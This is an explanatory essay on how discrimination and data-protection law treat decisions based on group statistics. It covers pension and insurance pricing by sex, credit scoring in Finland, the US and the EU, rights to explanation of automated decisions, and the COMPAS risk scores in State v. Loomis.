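A lender may have a legal reason to look more closely at an applicant even when it has no financial reason to. But discrimination law doesn't give anyone a general right to an accurate score. It forbids decisions based on certain traits, such as sex and race, sometimes even when the generalisation behind the decision is true. It allows decisions based on most other generalisations, including many that fit the applicant just as badly.

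### Pension contributions in Los Angeles

In the early 1970s, the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power required women to contribute 14.84% more to its pension fund than comparable men. Men and women with the same salary and service got the same monthly pension, but women, on average, would draw it for longer. Female employees sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate against "any individual" because of sex.

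The Supreme Court ruled for the women in Los Angeles v. Manhart (1978). The Court accepted that women as a class live longer than men, but said that "even a true generalization about the class is an insufficient reason" for treating someone worse if it doesn't apply to her (opinion reproduced by FindLaw). Many of the women would die sooner than the average man, and they would get nothing in retirement to make up for their years of smaller pay cheques.

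The department replied that without the extra charge, men would subsidise women. The Court answered that in group insurance the better risks always subsidise the worse ones. Unmarried workers, for instance, help pay for the pensions of married ones, and only habit makes one subsidy seem less fair than another. Women's pensions did cost more, but that was no defence, because Title VII doesn't allow employers to justify sex discrimination on grounds of cost.

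The women who would die early resemble the 230 reliable borrowers in the district who have a 42.5% risk of default, not the 570 whose income and credit history show that they are safe. The Court conceded that nobody could identify these women while the department was collecting contributions. It required men and women to contribute at the same rate, which replaces two group averages with one broader average and doesn't require the department to predict lifespans better. If all 10,000 men and 2,000 women earned the same, a single rate that raised the same total would be about 2.5% above the men's old rate and 11% below the women's. A woman who dies soon after retiring still pays for other people's long retirements, but at the same rate as a man who dies equally early.

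The Court described its approach as fairness to individuals rather than classes. That is true in the sense that no woman pays more because she is a woman. But contributions don't reflect each employee's own life expectancy, so women who live to 95 gain as much from the ruling as women who die at 66.

The ruling also had limits. The Court refused to order refunds, because pension managers could reasonably have thought the practice lawful and large repayments might ruin their funds. It also said an employer could set aside an equal sum for each employee and let each retiree buy the best pension available on the open market, where insurers could still take sex into account. In Arizona v. Norris (1983), the Court narrowed this second limit by ruling that an employer can't offer pensions from a few chosen insurers that all pay women less each month than men.

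Treating a group well overall is no defence either. Shin describes Connecticut v. Teal (1982), in which minority employees had failed a written test they needed to pass for promotion. The employer answered that it had ultimately promoted minority candidates at a higher rate than white ones. The Court held that this didn't defeat the employees' claim, since Title VII mainly protects the individual employee.

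### Insurance priced by sex in Europe

The EU went further with insurance. A 2004 directive barred insurers from charging individual men and women different premiums on the basis of sex, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) explain. But member states could make an exception where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium did so, and the consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals challenged its law.

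In 2011 the EU Court of Justice struck down the exception with effect from 21 December 2012. The Court reasoned that the directive aimed at equal premiums for men and women, but the exception had no time limit and could have kept premiums unequal forever. It did not find that the statistics were wrong. *Case Note Judgment of the European Court of Justice*, a commentary in the German Law Journal, reads the ruling as treating premiums based on sex as direct discrimination that nothing can justify. The Court's stated reason was narrower, although the practical result for insurers is the same.

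A careful young man benefits only partly. An insurer can no longer charge him more because men have more accidents, but it can still charge him more because young people do, since the directive covers only sex. The Commission's guidelines also allow prices based on factors that correlate with sex if those factors themselves affect the risk, such as engine size, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars.

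American credit law draws a similar line within a single statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). The Act forbids discrimination on grounds that include race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age (Mayer Brown, 2026). A lender may still use age in a statistically sound scoring system, as long as age doesn't count against applicants aged 62 or over. A reliable 25-year-old borrower may therefore get a worse score because other 25-year-olds default, but the lender may not lower her score because she is a woman.

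### A loan refusal in Finland

In July 2015 the lender Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a Finnish man in his thirties who was trying to buy building materials online. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the company first said that it didn't have to give a reason. It then explained that an outside scoring service had rated him by statistical methods that ignored his individual creditworthiness, and it agreed that this might seem unfair.

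The man had no record of missed payments. The service scored people by how common bad credit records were in the groups they belonged to. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. His age and his home in a thinly populated area also counted. Nobody had asked about his income. If he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish, he would have qualified for the loan.

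Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled in 2018 that this was discrimination on several grounds. Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, says in *Algorithms in credit scoring* that the tribunal classed it as direct discrimination. The tribunal banned the practice and set a fine of €100,000, payable only if the company continued. The company said it would appeal but never did. Equinet also reports that Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman believed other lenders were scoring people in the same way.

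On AlgorithmWatch's reading, a lender may still calculate such a score for someone with no credit history, but may not refuse a loan because of that score alone. This is close to what the 570 want, because a lender that can't rely on group statistics has to find out about the applicant. The tribunal didn't have to decide whether this man would have repaid. The ruling would protect him from refusal on these grounds even if a check of his income had shown he was a poor risk.

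The tribunal's reasoning is weak where it states that nobody's ability to repay can be deduced from where they live, even with statistical methods. If default is more common in one district than in another, an applicant's address is some evidence of her risk, though often poor evidence. The ruling is easier to defend on the ground that the lender used such evidence instead of asking for facts about the man himself.

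### Neutral rules that harm a protected group

A lender that records only postal codes doesn't use race or sex, but its rule may still count as indirect discrimination under EU law. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Neutrality Fallacy* that direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected trait. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts people with such a trait at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule is still lawful if it serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate to it. Weerts and colleagues warn that this defence can leave earlier injustice in place. For example, an employer may be able to justify selecting people by education even if discrimination partly caused the differences in education.

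American lawyers call the equivalent theory disparate impact. Under the Fair Housing Act, someone challenging a policy must first show that it causes a disparity. The defendant can then show that the policy is necessary for a legitimate interest. The challenger can still win by showing that another policy would serve this interest with a less discriminatory effect.

This last step could help many of the 570. Suppose most applicants in the original district are Black and most in the neighbouring district are white. A lender that scores people by their district's average refuses everyone in the first district and approves everyone in the second. With the finer score, it would approve most applicants in both districts and earn 56 loan values more. Unless the income and credit checks cost more than that, the challenger has found an alternative that is better for both sides. The 230 couldn't make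 this argument, because the finer score is already the better alternative and a lender using it would still refuse them.

Federal support for such claims has shrunk since April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, telling agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability. In June 2026 the Justice Department declared the federal guidelines on disparate impact in employment unconstitutional, but the employment statute and the Supreme Court's rulings on it haven't changed.

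In credit, the change came through Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* traces the regulation's "effects test" to 1977. The test prohibited neutral practices that disproportionately harmed protected groups unless the lender could justify them. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test and declared that ECOA doesn't recognise disparate impact. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the bureau had already stopped using the theory when supervising lenders.

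The CFPB argues that ECOA's text does not mention effects, and that the old regulation relied on what members of Congress had said about the law. Four organisations sued in May 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026), they respond that ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" certain traits, and that the Supreme Court relied on the same phrase when it recognised disparate impact in employment in 1971.

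The revised rule took effect on 21 July 2026. A later article from Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the lawsuit, and that both sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027. Lenders have to follow the rule unless the court sets it aside.

Disparate-impact claims are still possible under some state laws and, for home loans, under the Fair Housing Act. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the CFPB's rule to mainly affect credit cards, personal loans and most car loans (*CFPB's final rule recalibrates fair lending enforcement*, 2026). The CFPB expects some borrowers to get lower prices and others to face weaker legal protection or greater barriers to credit, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

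Choosing postal codes to keep out Black applicants is still illegal. But someone who suspects a bank of this must now prove intent, at least under the federal regulation for ordinary loans, and no one can tell from scores and outcomes alone why a bank ignored the other information it had.

The law also restricts lenders that want to help a group. According to the CFPB's summary of the new rule, *12 CFR Part 1002*, special credit programmes may no longer select borrowers by race, colour, national origin or sex. For the EU, Weerts and colleagues cite the Kalanke case, in which the Court of Justice rejected a policy of automatically preferring a woman over an equally qualified man. They argue, however, that correcting a model that predicts badly for one group should often count as avoiding discrimination, not as preferential treatment. On that view, a lender could collect better data about a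 group whose reliable members it tends to miss, as Reich proposed, without meeting the strict tests for quotas.

### Groups without a protected trait

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius tell the story of Alice and her €1,000 deposit in two versions. In one version, 90% of the people who share her type of car, postal code and range of birth years have dark skin. The deposit rule may then be indirect discrimination, and the electricity company has to justify it. In the other version, the group has the same ethnic make-up and the same share of women as the whole country. EU discrimination directives then give Alice nothing to invoke. (Her birth year is a matter of age, but the EU's directive on age discrimination covers only employment.)

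In both versions she can complain that she has never missed a payment, and the prediction is equally wrong about her if she never does. The versions differ only in the skin colour of the other people in the group. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius admit that the second version is far-fetched, because in many countries any rule that disadvantages poor people also disadvantages ethnic minorities. But insurers do use facts with no obvious link to a protected trait. Some Dutch companies charged more for car insurance if the customer's house number included a letter.

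Whether Alice can complain depends on how the law lists the traits it protects.

| Type of list | Example | Can Alice bring a claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed: only the listed traits count | EU directives on race, sex and employment | Only if the rule harms people with a listed trait |
| Semi-closed: the listed traits are examples | Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which ends with "other status" | Perhaps, if a court finds her situation similar enough to the examples |
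| Open: no traits are listed | Article 20 of the EU Charter, under which everyone is equal before the law | In principle, yes |

With a closed list of protected traits, companies know what they may do, elected lawmakers choose the traits, and trivial cases stay out of court. But a company can get around the list, even by accident, by using combinations of facts that aren't on it. An open list avoids this gap, but any difference in treatment might need a defence in court, even slightly different taxes on different cars.

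Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius prefer a semi-closed list of protected traits. The listed examples would guide courts and companies, and judges could add traits, such as poverty, when they came to see them as grounds of unfair treatment. The directives also limit the justifications for direct discrimination to a fixed set. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius think no one could write such a set for every use of algorithms, so they would let a company offer any justification, provided it showed that the difference in treatment serves a legitimate aim, is necessary for that aim and doesn't burden people disproportionately to it.

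They add that under such a law, someone could object to being treated the same as people who are relevantly different from her. The 570 could make this objection. A lender that refused the whole district would have to explain why it was necessary to ignore their credit histories, and on the figures used here it would struggle to do so if the histories were cheap to check. If the 230 objected, the lender could answer that it had already used every fact it had. The proposal would therefore probably help people whose low risk shows up in better data, but not people who merely turn out to repay.

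Existing semi-closed lists wouldn't help Alice much against an electricity company. People bring claims under the European Convention against states, and the EU Charter mainly binds EU institutions and member states applying EU law. But national law can apply to private companies. Finland's Non-Discrimination Act lists age, language and other traits, then adds "other personal characteristics", according to Finlex's *Yhdenvertaisuuden edistäminen*. This may explain how the tribunal could count the lender's use of the man's place of residence against it.

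Zuiderveen Borgesius recommended another solution in 2018, which is to write rules for each sector. For example, a 2023 EU directive on consumer credit, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, requires lenders to assess applicants using relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other financial circumstances. A borrower doesn't need a protected trait to benefit from this requirement, and a postal code alone would hardly satisfy it. The directive doesn't cover electricity contracts like Alice's.

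### Explanations and second looks

An applicant who doesn't know how a lender reached its decision can't easily show that the lender overlooked something. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the effects on them are serious. This right doesn't apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where a law authorises it or where the person has explicitly consented. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote in 2022 that courts and regulators had hardly applied these provisions, but two rulings of the EU Court of Justice have since given them more force.

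The first, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the weights secret. It argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no way to get the score explained, because the bank couldn't explain it and SCHUFA, which could, hadn't refused her the loan.

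Under the contract and consent exceptions, the applicant can at least give her own view, contest the decision and ask for a person to look at her case. This is useful to one of the 570, who can point to her income and credit history, but one of the 230 can ask for the same review and have no further facts to offer. The review gives neither of them a right to a different answer. The ruling sets no standard for how accurate a score must be, and it doesn't cover scores that have little influence on the lender.

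The second ruling came in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her finances inadequate. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough. The agency could, for example, explain how far changes in her data would have changed the result. If the agency claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must show that information to a regulator or court, which weighs the agency's interests against hers.

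A lender in the district that used the group-average score would have to explain to a refused applicant that she would have got the loan if she had lived in the neighbouring district, and that no change in her income would have made a difference. She could then argue that the lender had ignored relevant facts. With the finer score, one of the 230 might learn that a higher income would have changed the result. This tells her what to improve, but it doesn't show that the lender made a mistake, and she may not be able to raise her income.

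According to the EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*, data protection law also required the Finnish lender to tell a credit applicant about the logic of its automated decisions, their role in the result and their consequences for the applicant.

In the United States, a lender that refuses a completed credit application must send the applicant a notice of adverse action within 30 days of receiving it. The notice must state the specific main reasons for the refusal or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that her score was too low. The official commentary on Regulation B requires the lender to disclose the real reason even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear, and gives "age of automobile" as an example. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It may write "length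 of residence" without saying that she hadn't lived at her address for long enough.

If the lender used a credit report, the applicant can also get a free copy and dispute any errors. This helps someone whose file wrongly shows a default, but not someone whose file is correct and still unrepresentative. Federal credit law gives her no right to have a person reconsider the decision. Lenders must still send these notices, because the April 2026 rule changed other parts of Regulation B. The notices may now matter more, because an applicant who has to prove intent needs to know what the lender looked at.

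The new EU rules on consumer credit combine several of these rights. A borrower assessed by automated processing can ask the lender for a clear explanation, give her own view and request a human review. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classifies credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. It gives people seriously affected by decisions based on such systems a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

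European law in this area is not settled, however. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. At the same time, it proposed rewording the GDPR so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The rewording would make it easier for lenders to use the contract exception, though applicants could still ask for a human review afterwards.

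### Risk scores in sentencing and policing

Criminal courts have more reason than lenders to avoid judging people by group, but don't always do so. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing from a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge who sent him to prison for six years had seen his COMPAS scores, which rated him as likely to reoffend. Loomis argued that this violated his right to an individual sentence based on accurate information, because the scores came from data about other offenders and the company that made COMPAS kept its formula secret.

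The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's appeal in State v. Loomis (2016). It held that judges may consider COMPAS scores if they have independent reasons for the sentence. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, but they may use them to help decide whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. That decision is hard to separate from whether to imprison the offender. Reports that include the scores must warn that COMPAS identifies groups of high-risk offenders, "not a particular high-risk individual".

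The warning is correct, but it applies to every forecast, including one that a judge makes from experience. It doesn't help the judge decide how much weight to give a score when 42.5% of the people who receive it reoffend. The ruling assured Loomis that such a score wouldn't determine a sentence by itself and gave him the chance to check the answers and records behind it, but he couldn't find out how the tool weighed them.

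Loomis also objected that the tool took his sex into account. The court answered that men reoffend more often than women, so ignoring sex would make the scores less accurate. It therefore accepted a true generalisation about men, although the court in Manhart had rejected one about women. The outcomes differed partly because Loomis relied on the constitutional right to due process, not on a statute like Title VII that forbids the use of sex. The court also found no proof that the judge had given Loomis's sex any weight.

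Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited using AI to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment is based solely on profiling or personality traits. The recital explaining the ban refers to the presumption of innocence and says that people should "always be judged on their actual behaviour". Its examples of characteristics on which nobody should be judged in this way include place of residence, level of debt and type of car.

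The electricity company used two of these facts to set Alice's deposit, but the ban covers only predictions of crime. It also depends heavily on the word "solely". Police may use AI to support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective facts linked to the crime. The Act classifies tools that predict reoffending as high-risk, rather than banning them, if they use more than profiling, so a European court could probably still consult a tool like COMPAS alongside the facts of a proven offence.
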